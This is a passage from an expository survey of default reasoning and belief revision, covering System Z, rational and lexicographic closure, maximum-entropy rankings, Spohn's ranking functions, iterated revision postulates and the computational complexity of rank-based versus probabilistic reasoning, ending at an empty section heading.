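Boutilier gives an example without any subclasses. Someone normally walks to school when it rains and normally has a meeting on Fridays. On a rainy Friday when the person has not walked, System Z does not let us conclude that there is a meeting. The problem also arises with exceptions to exceptions. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (2026), which applies rational closure to a simple language for describing categories, gives a three-level example. Young people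 normally have a certain trait, drug users are normally young but lack it, and controlled drug users normally have it. Because controlled drug users are exceptional drug users, it does not follow under rational closure that they are normally young.

Lehmann and Magidor knew of the problem and defended the lack of a conclusion. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure does not conclude that Jon is blond. If short Swedes turn out to be mostly blond, one can add a rule that says so. But if the system had concluded that Jon is blond, and only half of short Swedes turned out to be blond, one could not correct it by adding "short Swedes are normally not blond", because that would be false too.

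This argument proves too much. If only half of red birds flew, "red birds normally do not fly" would be just as false. Yet Lehmann and Magidor want "red birds normally fly" to follow until there is evidence against it.

### Counting violations and adding penalties

One way to restore the wings is to count violations. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Benferhat and colleagues in 1993 and Lehmann in 1995 independently proposed the "lexicographic closure". It keeps the priorities of System Z but compares worlds by how many rules of the highest priority each violates. If two worlds tie, it compares their violations at the next priority, and so on. A flightless penguin violates one rule of priority 0 if it has wings and two if it doesn't, so penguins normally have wings. Lehmann explains in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* that the lexicographic closure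 extends the rational closure, so no earlier conclusion is lost.

Another way to build a ranking is to add up a penalty for every rule a world violates. This idea came from probability theory. In *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl interpret a default A → B as requiring that B have a probability of at least 1 − ε given A. From the many probability functions that satisfy a set of such requirements, they select the one with the greatest entropy, which is the sum of −p(w) log p(w) over all worlds w. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the worlds.

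As ε shrinks, the probability of a world becomes proportional to a product with one factor for each rule the world violates. Each factor is of the order of some power of ε, and that power is the rule's penalty. The rank of a world is therefore the sum of the penalties of the rules it violates:

κ(w) = Σ cᵢ, over the rules i that w violates.

We can find the penalties because an even spread makes exceptions as probable as the rules allow. The probability of ¬B given A is therefore ε, unless other rules already make exceptions to A → B rarer. In terms of ranks, this means the least surprising exception to a rule is exactly 1 above the least surprising case that conforms to it. For the four rules about birds and penguins, this works out as follows.

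- **Birds fly.** An ordinary flying bird has rank 0. The least surprising exception violates only this rule, so the penalty is 1.
- **Birds have wings.** The same reasoning gives a penalty of 1.
- **Penguins do not fly.** The least surprising grounded penguin violates "birds fly" and has rank 1. The least surprising flying penguin violates only "penguins do not fly" and must have rank 2, so the penalty is 2.
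- **Penguins are birds.** The least surprising penguin that is a bird has rank 1. The least surprising one that is not violates only this rule, so the penalty is again 2.

The three methods compare as follows for penguins that are birds.

| Penguin | Rank in System Z+ | Violations at priority 1 | Violations at priority 0 | Maximum-entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, with wings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
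| Grounded, without wings | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Flying, with wings | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Flying, without wings | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under the maximum-entropy ranking, penguins normally have wings, and Bourne and Parsons show that this holds for any strengths of the four rules. In other cases the strengths can change the conclusions, and for some strengths the equations have no solution. Finding the penalties can also take much more computation than System Z+ needs.

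Gabriele Kern-Isberner introduced "c-representations", which keep the sum but do not require maximum entropy. *A Constraint Logic Programming Approach for Computing Ordinal Conditional Functions* (Beierle, Kern-Isberner and Södler, 2011) allows any penalties of 0 or more, as long as every rule holds in the resulting ranking. Its program looks for penalties with the smallest total. For the four rules above plus "kiwis are birds", the paper gives a ranking in which grounded penguins have rank 1 with wings and rank 2 without.

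Minimizing the total penalty does not always produce a single ranking. Beierle and colleagues give the example of "birds fly", "birds are animals" and "flying birds are animals". The smallest possible total is 2, which can come from penalties of 1, 1 and 0 or of 1, 0 and 1. The choice affects what follows about birds that do not fly. With penalties of 1, 1 and 0, such a bird has rank 1 if it is an animal and rank 2 if it is not, so birds that do not fly are normally animals. With penalties of 1, 0 and 1, the rank is 1 in both cases, so it does not follow that they are normally animals or that they normally are not.

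In System P, "flying birds are animals" follows from "birds fly" and "birds are animals", so listing it adds no information, yet it creates the ambiguity. Maximum entropy leads to a penalty of 1 for each of the other two rules and 0 for the redundant one. The most even probability distribution that satisfies those two rules makes flying and being an animal independent among birds, so it already satisfies the redundant rule.

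### What justifies one ranking over another

The main argument for maximum entropy is that choosing any other distribution means assuming something that the rules do not state. Bourne and Parsons use this argument to uncover an assumption in the lexicographic closure, which they show is equivalent to maximum entropy with specially chosen strengths. In their example, bears are dangerous and like honey, teddies are bears but not dangerous, and teddies with loose glass eyes are dangerous. Maximum entropy reproduces the lexicographic order if the two rules about bears have strength 1, the two general rules about teddies have strength 2, and the rule about loose eyes has strength 7. The strengths climb steeply because violating one high-priority rule has to outweigh violating all the rules below it.

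Someone who wrote down these five rules may not have meant that. A rule's strength also depends on which other rules are on the list, whereas with maximum entropy the user can set each strength separately. Bourne and Parsons, in *Extending the Maximum Entropy Approach*, go further and propose maximum entropy as a benchmark for judging other default systems.

However, maximum entropy does not always preserve the conclusions of rational closure. Suppose the list also includes "birds normally have beaks", with a penalty of 1, and we learn that a certain bird is a penguin and that it either flies or has neither wings nor a beak. If it flies, the lowest possible rank is 2. If it does not fly, it has neither wings nor a beak, so it violates three rules about birds and has rank 3. Maximum entropy therefore implies that the penguin flies. System Z and the lexicographic closure imply that it does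 not, because a penguin that does not fly violates only rules of priority 0. Anyone who adopts maximum entropy must reject Lehmann and Magidor's proposal that a reasonable system should yield at least the rational closure. The rules alone do not determine whether several minor exceptions can outweigh a major one.

Adding penalties also makes the conclusions depend on the wording of the rules. Suppose we replace "birds fly" and "birds have wings" with the single rule "birds fly and have wings". System P treats the two versions as equivalent. But a penguin that doesn't fly violates the combined rule whether or not it has wings, so penguins again fail to inherit wings under both maximum entropy and the lexicographic closure. Rational closure avoids this dependence because, as Lehmann and Magidor prove, adding rules derivable in System P never changes a rank.

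The dependence on wording may be justified if the wording carries meaning. Bourne and Parsons report that Lehmann distinguished two readings of defaults. On the "prototypical" reading, the rules describe a typical bird and imply little about an atypical one. On the "presumptive" reading, each rule is a separate presumption, and an exception to one is no reason to give up another. Lehmann considers rational closure correct for the prototypical reading. Its failure to infer that an atypical bird has wings is a fault only if the rules are presumptions, which is how people would usually intend "birds fly" and "birds have wings".

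Recent work has clarified how the systems relate but has not produced one ranking for every purpose. In *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics*, Leisegang, Casini and Meyer (2025) compare c-representations with a method for querying inconsistent databases, which gives each general statement a weight and adds it once for every individual that violates the statement. They prove that for any c-representation, some choice of weights produces the same order. The converse requires further conditions because arbitrary weights may not make every rule hold. For example, if "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" both have weight 1, flying and non-flying penguins tie, so the penguin rule fails.

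Both closures also extend to richer logics, where rational closure still has the drowning problem. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* applies them to the views of different professions. Physicists normally hold that gravity varies and that the law of inertia is true. Engineers normally share the physicists' outlook but treat gravity as constant. Lexicographic closure lets us infer that engineers accept the law of inertia, but rational closure does not.

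The lexicographic closure has a problem with rules about what people ought to do, which *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) calls the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". Suppose one should not eat with one's fingers, except that one should when eating asparagus. The closure then implies that one should not eat asparagus. The same kind of inference is harmless when the rules are about beliefs. If birds normally fly and penguins normally do not, then birds are normally not penguins. James Delgrande's 2020 alternative avoids the prohibition on asparagus, but only because it also loses the general duty not to eat with one's fingers, which is the drowning problem again.

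## Revising beliefs when something surprising is learned

A ranking built from default rules describes what is normal before an agent learns anything about a particular case. New information changes both what the agent believes and how surprising the agent should find everything else. The standard theory of belief revision covers only the change in beliefs.

### The AGM postulates

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published that theory, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It takes a belief set K and new information A, and places conditions on the revised belief set K ∗ A. If A is compatible with K, the agent simply adds A and draws the consequences. If A contradicts K, the agent must also give up some beliefs in K. In Huber's version, the conditions are as follows.

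| Postulate | What it requires of K ∗ A |
|---|---|
| Closure | The new beliefs are closed under logic. |
| Success | They include A. |
| Inclusion | They contain nothing that does not follow from K and A together. |
| Preservation | If A does not contradict K, the agent keeps every old belief. |
| Congruence | Only the content of A matters, not its wording. |
| Consistency | The new beliefs are consistent unless A is itself a contradiction. |
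| Conjunction 1 and 2 | Revising by "A and B" is the same as revising by A and then adding B, if B does not contradict K ∗ A. |

Whether revision of this kind can agree with Bayesian conditioning is a separate question, since the postulates do not mention probabilities.

An agent satisfies all these conditions exactly when some plausibility order determines its revisions. The agent initially believes whatever is true in all the most normal worlds, and after learning A it believes whatever is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true. It therefore believes B after learning A exactly when the default "if A then normally B" holds in the order.

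Huber illustrates a gap in AGM with the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and believes that forecasts are never wrong. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days. She gives up her belief about Wednesday because she holds it less firmly than her trust in forecasts. Then Tuesday turns out to be dry, so either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are sometimes wrong. AGM does not determine which she should conclude, because the first revision used her old ordering of beliefs by firmness to produce a new belief set, but no new ordering. Gärdenfors and Hans Rott's principle of "categorical matching" excludes theories like AGM, because it requires an agent's state to have the same form before and after a revision.

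### Postulates for repeated revision

In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates that apply to an agent's whole epistemic state, which includes the order of worlds as well as the beliefs. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) gives each postulate in two equivalent forms, one about beliefs and one about the order.

| | After revising by A and then by B | When the agent revises by A |
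|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B entails A, the beliefs are the same as after revising by B alone. | The order among A-worlds stays the same. |
| C2 | If B contradicts A, the beliefs are again the same as after revising by B alone. | The order among the other worlds stays the same. |
| C3 | If revising by B alone leads to belief in A, so does revising by A and then B. | An A-world that was more normal than a ¬A-world remains so. |
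| C4 | If revising by B alone does not lead to disbelief in A, neither does revising by A and then B. | An A-world that was at least as normal as a ¬A-world remains so. |

By C1, learning that Tweety is a bird and then that Tweety is a penguin has the same result as learning only that Tweety is a penguin. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) describes C1, C3 and C4 as fairly uncontroversial but reports criticism of C2. Suppose an agent with no opinion about a circuit learns that its adder and multiplier both work, and then that the multiplier does not. By C2, the agent must end up as if it had never received the first report, with no opinion about the adder, even though the second report gives no reason to doubt the adder. The problem disappears if the agent treats the first report as two, one that the adder works followed by one that the multiplier works. By C2, learning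 that the multiplier does not work then cancels only the report that it does, so the agent ends up as if it had learned that the adder works and then that the multiplier does not. An agent that has learned only that the adder works has no opinion about the multiplier, so the news about the multiplier contradicts none of its beliefs, and by Preservation it still believes that the adder works.

The four postulates still allow very different methods. Natural revision moves only the most normal A-worlds to the front of the order and leaves the rest in place. Lexicographic revision moves all A-worlds ahead of all other worlds. Booth and Meyer describe these as the two extremes the postulates permit. They reject natural revision because it can completely discard the previous piece of information, and propose "restrained revision", which changes as little as possible while avoiding this fault.

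Natural and lexicographic revision lead Sophia to different conclusions when Tuesday is dry. Before Monday, she considered a dry Tuesday with no forecast of rain less surprising than a dry Tuesday after such a forecast. Natural revision keeps that ordering, so she concludes that she misheard. Lexicographic revision ranks every world with the forecast as more plausible than every world without it, so she concludes that the forecast was wrong. The postulates permit both conclusions.

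### Spohn's rule and Jeffrey's rule

Spohn's rule makes the result depend on how firmly the agent accepts the new information. If the agent learns E with firmness n, ¬E ends up at rank n, and the new rank of any proposition A is

κ′(A) = min{κ(A ∣ E), κ(A ∣ ¬E) + n}.

The E-worlds move down until the lowest has rank 0, and the ¬E-worlds move until the lowest has rank n. Distances within each group stay the same. If n is infinite, the ¬E-worlds are ruled out and the rule reduces to plain conditioning. If n is 0, the agent has no opinion on E afterward. Giving up a belief in this way, without adopting its negation, is called contraction.

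The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed a rule of the same form for probabilities. If evidence changes the probability of E to q, then

p′(A) = p(A ∣ E) × q + p(A ∣ ¬E) × (1 − q).

Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 birds are penguins, which cannot fly, and that 940 of the other 990 birds can. If a glimpse of one bird raises the probability that it is a penguin to 0.8, Jeffrey's rule gives the probability that it flies as 0 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or about 0.19. Spohn's rule for plausibility ranks has the same form, but it takes the minimum where Jeffrey's rule adds and adds where Jeffrey's rule multiplies.

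Both rules assume that the evidence changes the agent's opinion of E, but not their opinion of anything else given E or given ¬E. A proposition independent of E therefore remains independent of it. Belief revision theorists also use a different sense of independence. Rohit Parikh's relevance axiom requires that if a belief set divides into parts about separate subjects, information about one subject should leave beliefs about the others unchanged. Aravanis and colleagues (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that Spohn's rule is inconsistent with this axiom. A ranking can connect two subjects even when the belief set shows no connection, and defenders of Spohn's rule can reply that rankings are meant to represent such connections.

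Spohn's rule satisfies the AGM postulates for any n above 0. It also satisfies the four postulates for repeated revision, as long as the agent does not end up less sure of E than before. The result is another ranking function, so the agent can use the rule again.

### A belief lost and regained

Huber uses ranks to model both of Sophia's revisions. On Monday she accepts the forecast with firmness 13, and on Tuesday she accepts with the same firmness that it is dry.

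| Proposition | Rank at first | After the forecast | After the dry Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday will be sunny | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Wednesday will not be sunny | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday is dry | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Forecasts are not always right | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| The forecast predicts rain | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The forecast does not predict rain | 0 | 13 | 11 |

On Monday, a sunny Wednesday has rank 7 given the forecast, because the forecast would have to be wrong, and rank 0 otherwise. Its new rank is min{7, 0 + 13} = 7, so Sophia now disbelieves that Wednesday will be sunny. A dry Tuesday has rank 7 given the forecast and rank 5 otherwise, so its new rank is min{7, 5 + 13} = 7.

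When Tuesday is dry, Sophia has two explanations to compare. The least surprising world with a dry Tuesday has rank 7 if she heard the forecast correctly and rank 5 + 13 = 18 if she misheard it. Subtracting 7 from each leaves 0 and 11, so she still believes that the forecast predicted rain and concludes that forecasts are not always right. The forecast no longer gives her enough reason to expect a wet Wednesday. Among the worlds with a dry Tuesday, the lowest rank is 7 with a sunny Wednesday and 8 without one. She therefore believes with firmness 1 that Wednesday will be sunny, as she did at first.

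If Sophia had accepted the forecast with firmness 1, she would have compared 7 with 5 + 1 = 6 and concluded that she misheard. With firmness 2, the explanations would have tied. Natural and lexicographic revision each fix one of these answers in advance, whereas under Spohn's rule the answer depends on how clearly she heard the forecast. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) compares such methods by the states each can reach through some sequence of revisions. Lexicographic revision can produce any order from a state of complete ignorance, but it can never make two worlds tie if one was more normal than the other, so it could not represent Sophia's indecision at firmness 2.

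### Two readings of uncertain evidence

Goldszmidt and Pearl distinguish two readings of a report such as "I'm fairly sure that E." On the "all things considered" reading, the report is a final verdict, and the number attached to it is how firmly the agent should believe E afterwards, which is the n in Spohn's rule. On the "nothing else considered" reading, the report is one more piece of evidence, and the number is the size of the shift that the report alone justifies. To make a shift of size L, the agent adds L to the rank of every ¬E-world and then lowers all the ranks equally until the lowest is 0.

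The shift also has a counterpart in probability, where the agent multiplies the odds of E by a factor λ:

p′(E) / p′(¬E) = λ × p(E) / p(¬E).

Here λ is the probability of the observation if E is true, divided by its probability if E is false.

In Goldszmidt and Pearl's example, Mary and Bill are invited to a party, and if Mary goes, Bill normally stays home. The rule has strength 4, so System Z+ gives rank 5 to the case where both go and rank 0 to every other case. Mary is very well dressed, which is evidence of firmness 3 that she will go. A friend then reports, also with firmness 3, that Bill plans to go.

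| Who goes | At first | After seeing Mary's dress | Friend's report as a shift of 3 | Friend's report as a final firmness of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Only Bill | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the friend has not seen Mary's dress, the shift is the natural reading. The two pieces of evidence then balance, and the agent believes that exactly one of the two will go but has no opinion on which. If the friend has already taken everything into account, the agent should adopt the friend's final firmness, and concludes that Bill will go and Mary will not. The rank of Mary's going is then 2. (Goldszmidt and Pearl print 3, but their own formula gives 2.)

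Shifts lead to the same result in any order, because the agent only adds numbers to worlds, but the order of final verdicts matters. If the agent first fixes belief in Bill's going at 3 and then belief in Mary's going at 3, it concludes that Mary will go and Bill will not. The later verdict overrides the earlier one, which makes sense only if the later verdict takes the earlier evidence into account. Shifts also accumulate, so separate reports of strengths 3 and 2 in favour of E together shift belief by 5. If two default rules with different strengths support the same conclusion, however, System Z+ uses only the stronger one, because nothing in the rules implies that they provide independent reasons.

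### Evidence that the agent had ruled out

Conditioning on E divides by the probability of E, so it is undefined when that probability is 0. An agent who has given probability 0 to Tweety's being a penguin has no way to respond on discovering that Tweety is one. An agent who disbelieves it with any finite rank can still revise its beliefs by subtracting that rank. Only an infinite rank causes the same problem, because the conditional rank would then be ∞ − ∞. Huber lists two conventions for this case, neither of which recovers any information about it. One gives every proposition rank ∞, and the agent disbelieves everything. The other gives rank 0 to every proposition except ∅, and the agent suspends judgment on nearly everything.

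A finite rank corresponds to a low probability, not probability 0, so the contrast is smaller than it first appears. Someone who gives each of the eight Tweety worlds a positive probability can recover from any surprise about Tweety. Ranks add the ability to accept a proposition outright, combine it freely with other beliefs, and still give it up later.

A probabilist can reply by never assigning probability 0 to anything possible. This works when there are finitely many worlds, but not when there are uncountably many, such as one for each exact weight that Tweety might have. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. The rest must get 0. A ranking, by contrast, can give every world a finite rank, even when there are uncountably many. Conditioning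 on E also reduces the probability of ¬E to 0. To avoid this, the agent has to use Jeffrey's rule and never become certain of the evidence. Similarly, n must stay finite in Spohn's rule.

Another reply is to take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. Popper functions do this, and they assign a probability to B given A even when A has probability 0. They can handle one surprise, but Huber points out that conditioning a Popper function produces an ordinary probability function, which brings back the problem of repeated revision. One could keep a Popper function after learning A by letting the new probability of B given C be the old probability of B given both A and C. But if C contradicts A, they cannot both be true, so the agent still could not recover from having learned A by mistake. Huber adds that Jeffrey's rule has no straightforward version for Popper functions,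 which leaves no obvious way to learn A with less than certainty.

Lexicographic probabilities use a list of probability functions in order of priority. To condition on E, the agent uses the first function that gives E a positive probability. The position of that function behaves like a rank, since "A or B" first receives a positive probability at the earlier of the positions for A and B. The list therefore lets the agent recover from surprises by adding a ranking to probability. As with ranks, an agent who discards the ¬E-worlds from every function on the list cannot recover if E later turns out to be false.

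Goldszmidt and Pearl keep the default rules fixed, list observations separately, and condition the original ranking on the current list. If an observation turns out to be mistaken, the agent deletes it and conditions the original ranking on the remaining ones. A probabilist can do the same by keeping the original probabilities. This allows recovery from mistaken observations, even those the agent treated as certain, but it requires a record of the evidence. It does not help with propositions that the original probabilities or ranks ruled out.

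### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

In Sophia's case, the conclusion depends on whether the firmness of the forecast is 1 or 3, so we need to know what the numbers mean. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, concedes that ranks "look arbitrary and seem to lack intuitive access". If two ranking functions order all propositions the same way but give them different numbers, it is not obvious how the agents they describe differ. He answers that the agents would behave differently when giving up several beliefs in succession.

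Suppose Tweety's enclosure is empty and the keeper believes that Tweety is at the vet. Other possible explanations are a fox, with rank 1, an escape, with rank 3, a flood, with rank 4, and a theft, with rank 5. Each excludes the others. A single contraction reveals which of two disbeliefs is weaker. If the keeper stops disbelieving "escape or theft", the escape becomes a live possibility and the theft does not. Further contractions reveal the sizes of the gaps:

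1. The keeper stops disbelieving "escape or theft". Both ranks fall by 3, so escape has rank 0 and theft has rank 2.
2. The keeper stops disbelieving "fox or flood". Both ranks fall by 1, so fox has rank 0 and flood has rank 3.
3. The keeper stops disbelieving "theft or flood". Both ranks fall by 2, so theft has rank 0 and flood has rank 1.

The keeper now thinks theft is possible but still believes there was no flood. This shows that the gap between escape and theft is smaller than the gap between fox and flood. If theft had started at rank 8 instead of 5, the order of the explanations would have been the same, but after the same three steps the keeper would have thought a flood was possible and believed there was no theft. An observer could tell the two keepers apart just by asking what they believe at the end.

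*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) shows that comparisons of this kind determine the whole ranking function, up to multiplication by a constant. It also gives the laws that an agent's contractions must obey. One law corresponds to Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. Another requires that giving up disbelief in two mutually exclusive propositions has the same result in either order. Revision cannot replace contraction in this procedure, because the result of a second revision depends on the firmness of the first, which is one of the numbers the procedure is supposed to measure.

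The result is only a partial answer to the charge of arbitrariness. The unit is still a convention, and Spohn's measurement theory uses real numbers, so ranks need not be whole numbers. The theory also requires that for every proposition of finite rank there be at least six mutually exclusive propositions with the same rank. The eight worlds in the Tweety example are too few for this. In a small example, the comparisons may fit several sets of ratios. The procedure also works only for agents who obey the laws. Spohn admits that people have no reliable intuitions about differences between ranks, and relies instead on their judgments about what they would still believe after giving up a belief.

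Huber defines ranks by numbers of independent, minimally reliable sources, which gives them a meaning that doesn't depend on contractions. *Belief Revision II* (Huber 2013) uses this definition to argue for the arithmetic of ranks. An agent's beliefs stay consistent and closed under logic through every update if and only if these numbers obey the laws of ranks and the agent updates by conditioning or by rules such as Spohn's. The argument has no force for someone who, like Kyburg, rejects closure. Huber also acknowledges that the sources are idealized, since real ones are usually neither independent nor minimally reliable.

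Raising the threshold for disbelief above 0 still gives a consistent and closed belief set, but Raidl and Rott's *Threshold-based belief change* shows that it violates Preservation. Suppose an agent disbelieves only what has a rank above 1. If ¬B has rank 2, the agent believes B. Let A have rank 1, and "A and ¬B" rank 2. The agent does not disbelieve A, so by Preservation, learning A should not make the agent give up any beliefs. But the rank of ¬B given A is 2 − 1 = 1, which is not above the threshold, so the agent loses the belief in B.

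The label "number-free" therefore suits plausibility orders but not ranking functions. An agent with only an order can revise once without numbers, and can keep revising if a fixed method, such as lexicographic revision, supplies each new order. Rott's "two-dimensional" revision is an intermediate option in which the new information includes a comparison. For instance, Sophia might learn that Tuesday is dry and that she should believe this at least as firmly as she trusts forecasts. Reports can then differ in strength without numbers, though several methods can satisfy the same comparison. Ranks remove that freedom by specifying the exact firmness. Hild and Spohn's result means that an agent who obeys their laws in a rich enough setting revises as if the numbers were there. The agent need not be aware of the numbers, since yes-or-no answers about belief can reveal them.

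## Whether rankings are cheaper to compute with and to obtain

Computers might need less time to reason with rankings than with probabilities, and people might find rankings easier to supply. These are separate claims, because a judgment that takes a second to make can be very hard to combine with other judgments.

### The cost of System Z+

A full ranking is impractical to write out for more than a few propositions because it covers every possible world. Twenty propositions give about a million worlds, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. A practical method therefore has to work from the rules without listing the worlds.

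Goldszmidt and Pearl measure how much computation System Z+ needs by counting satisfiability tests, each of which checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. They had conjectured that setting the priorities of n rules would take an exponential number of tests, but then found a method that needs on the order of n² log n. Once the priorities are set, answering a query takes on the order of log n tests.

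Binary search keeps the number of tests small. Suppose 100 rules have priorities and we want the rank of A. We first test whether some A-world obeys the 50 rules with the highest priorities. If one does, we search the other 50 rules. If none does, every A-world violates at least one of the top 50, so we search those. Each test halves the candidates, so we need about seven. To find out whether B normally holds given A, we search twice, for the ranks of A ∩ B and A ∩ ¬B. Setting the priorities takes longer because each round may require a search for every remaining rule and may settle only one of them. For n rules, this can take on the order of n² log n tests, or about 66,000 for 100 rules, but we only have to repeat it if the rules change.

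How long a test takes depends on the rules. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem, and no known method solves NP-complete problems that quickly. The tests are fast, however, for Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B, then C" or "A and B are not both true". "Birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" are all Horn rules, but "guests are friends or colleagues" is not. With Horn rules, System Z+ as a whole runs in polynomial time.

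Goldszmidt and Pearl cite a proof that computing the maximum-entropy ranking's priorities and answering queries with it is NP-hard, even for Horn rules. In System Z+ only the worst violation counts, so there are at most as many levels to search as there are rules. Under maximum entropy the penalties add up, so one has to find the combination of violations with the lowest total, and 100 rules have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Both systems produce rankings, so using ranks alone does not make reasoning easy to compute. Counting only the worst violation makes System Z+ easier to compute, but it also prevents the system from concluding that penguins have wings because they are birds.

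Uncertain evidence requires more computation. If each report shifts belief by a given amount, the agent can process the reports one at a time, and each calculation again takes about log n tests. But the shifted ranking no longer has a compact description in terms of rules, so the agent has to redo the calculation for every new question. Reports that state a final firmness take more work because their order matters. The agent has to process them together and work out a firmness for every combination of the reported propositions, which Goldszmidt and Pearl call "hopeless" when there are many observations.

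*Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) gives timings for rational closure, which is System Z+ with all strengths at 0. In answer set programming, the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver looks for one. The paper's program assigns each rule to a level, rejects assignments that lead to contradictions, and keeps the one with the lowest levels. The paper compares it with InfOCF, an existing solver written in Python, on sets of 25 to 325 rules. With 325 rules, the program took about 0.011 seconds on a laptop and InfOCF took about 0.12 seconds. The tests stopped there because InfOCF failed with a recursion error.

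These timings show that a few hundred simple rules are manageable, but the test was easy. Every rule linked one simple statement or its negation to another, and satisfiability can be checked in polynomial time for such rules. Every query was already a rule in the set, so the correct answer was always yes. Dennison and colleagues leave rules that contain "and" or "or" for later work.

### Networks of ranks and of probabilities

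A Bayesian network specifies probabilities without listing every world. It is a diagram with arrows to each variable from those it directly depends on, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. If each of 20 yes-or-no variables depends directly on at most two others, 80 numbers are enough to determine the probabilities of all the worlds, of which there are about a million. The same diagram also works with tables of conditional ranks and needs about as many numbers.

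Inference is NP-hard in general in both Bayesian networks and networks of ranks, because either kind can encode a test of whether a logical formula is satisfiable. The network has one variable for each letter in the formula and one for each "and", "or" and "not". In a network of ranks, both values of every letter get rank 0, and any wrong result of an "and", "or" or "not" gets rank 1. The proposition that the whole formula is true then has rank 0 exactly when some assignment of truth values to the letters makes the formula true. In a Bayesian network, each value of a letter gets probability ½ and each wrong result gets probability 0, so the proposition has positive probability in exactly the same cases.

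Unlike the rank, the probability gives the number of assignments that make the formula true, since it is that number divided by the number of all assignments. Counting these assignments is thought to be harder than finding out whether there are any. Ranks avoid the counting because the rank of a proposition depends only on its least surprising world. But someone with a Bayesian network can also skip the sum and look for the single most probable world, so much of the saved computation comes from solving an easier problem rather than from using ranks.

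### Where the difficulty jumps

A different computational problem arises when someone has only partial information about the probabilities. They may believe, for instance, that flying is more likely than singing and that colour is independent of flight, and want to know whether these beliefs are consistent. Checking whether a conclusion follows involves the same problem, since a conclusion follows exactly when its negation is inconsistent with the premises. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, determine how hard it is to check consistency in a range of formal languages.

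| What the statements can express | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Flying is at least as likely as singing. | NP-complete |
| Comparisons of sums | Flying is at least twice as likely as singing. | NP-complete |
| Conditional comparisons, same condition on both sides | Given a penguin, swimming is at least as likely as flying. | NP-complete |
| Equality and independence | Being red is independent of flying. | ∃ℝ-complete |
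| Whether one thing makes another more likely | Being a duck makes swimming more likely. | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Conditional comparisons, any conditions | Flying given a duck is at least as likely as swimming given a penguin. | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Any sums and products | The probability of flying is at least the square of the probability of singing. | ∃ℝ-complete |

The class ∃ℝ ("exists R") contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real-number solution. Another ∃ℝ-complete problem is finding the smallest number of guards who can together see all of a polygonal art gallery.

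The languages in the first three rows involve only addition. If a list of such statements is consistent, it is satisfied by some probability function that gives positive probability to no more worlds than the list has symbols and uses only fractions with short numerators and denominators. A computer can check a proposed solution of that size quickly, so deciding whether a list is consistent is in NP.

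Multiplication removes this guarantee. Suppose that A ∩ B is as likely as its negation, and that A given B is as likely as B. Then p(A ∩ B) = ½, but also p(A ∩ B) = p(B) × p(A ∣ B) = p(B)². The probability of B must therefore be 1/√2, which is irrational. Neither statement contains a number or a product, but the second compares probabilities under different conditions, which introduces multiplication. Such comparisons are therefore in the same class as unrestricted sums and products. When both sides have the same condition C, p(C) cancels, and p(A ∣ C) ≥ p(B ∣ C) amounts to p(A ∩ C) ≥ p(B ∩ C).

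Defaults fall on the easier side if we read them as probability thresholds. "Birds fly with probability at least 0.9" means 10 × p(bird and flies) ≥ 9 × p(bird), which needs only sums of probabilities. A set of defaults moves to the harder side when we add the assumption that colour is independent of flight, which lets us infer that red birds fly.

Ranks avoid this jump because their laws for conditional ranks and independence use only sums and differences. To show that a list of statements about ranks is consistent, we need only name one least surprising world for each proposition on the list, give the ranks of those worlds, and rule out all the others. We then check a set of linear inequalities. The problem therefore stays in NP even when the statements include independence and comparisons of conditional ranks.

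The size of this advantage depends on whether the class ∃ℝ is larger than NP, which is conjectured but unproved. ∃ℝ includes NP and is included in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Ibeling and colleagues described the question as open in 2023. Their results also concern the worst case and incomplete information. Someone who already has all the probabilities can compare two conditional probabilities with two divisions.

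Leaving out arithmetic does not make the logic simpler either. Ibeling and colleagues give a short list of axioms for comparing sums of probabilities, but prove that no finite list is enough for comparing probabilities without sums. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proposed the natural axiom that removing the worlds two propositions share does not change which is more likely. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that an order can satisfy this axiom and still not match any probability function.

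### What people have to supply

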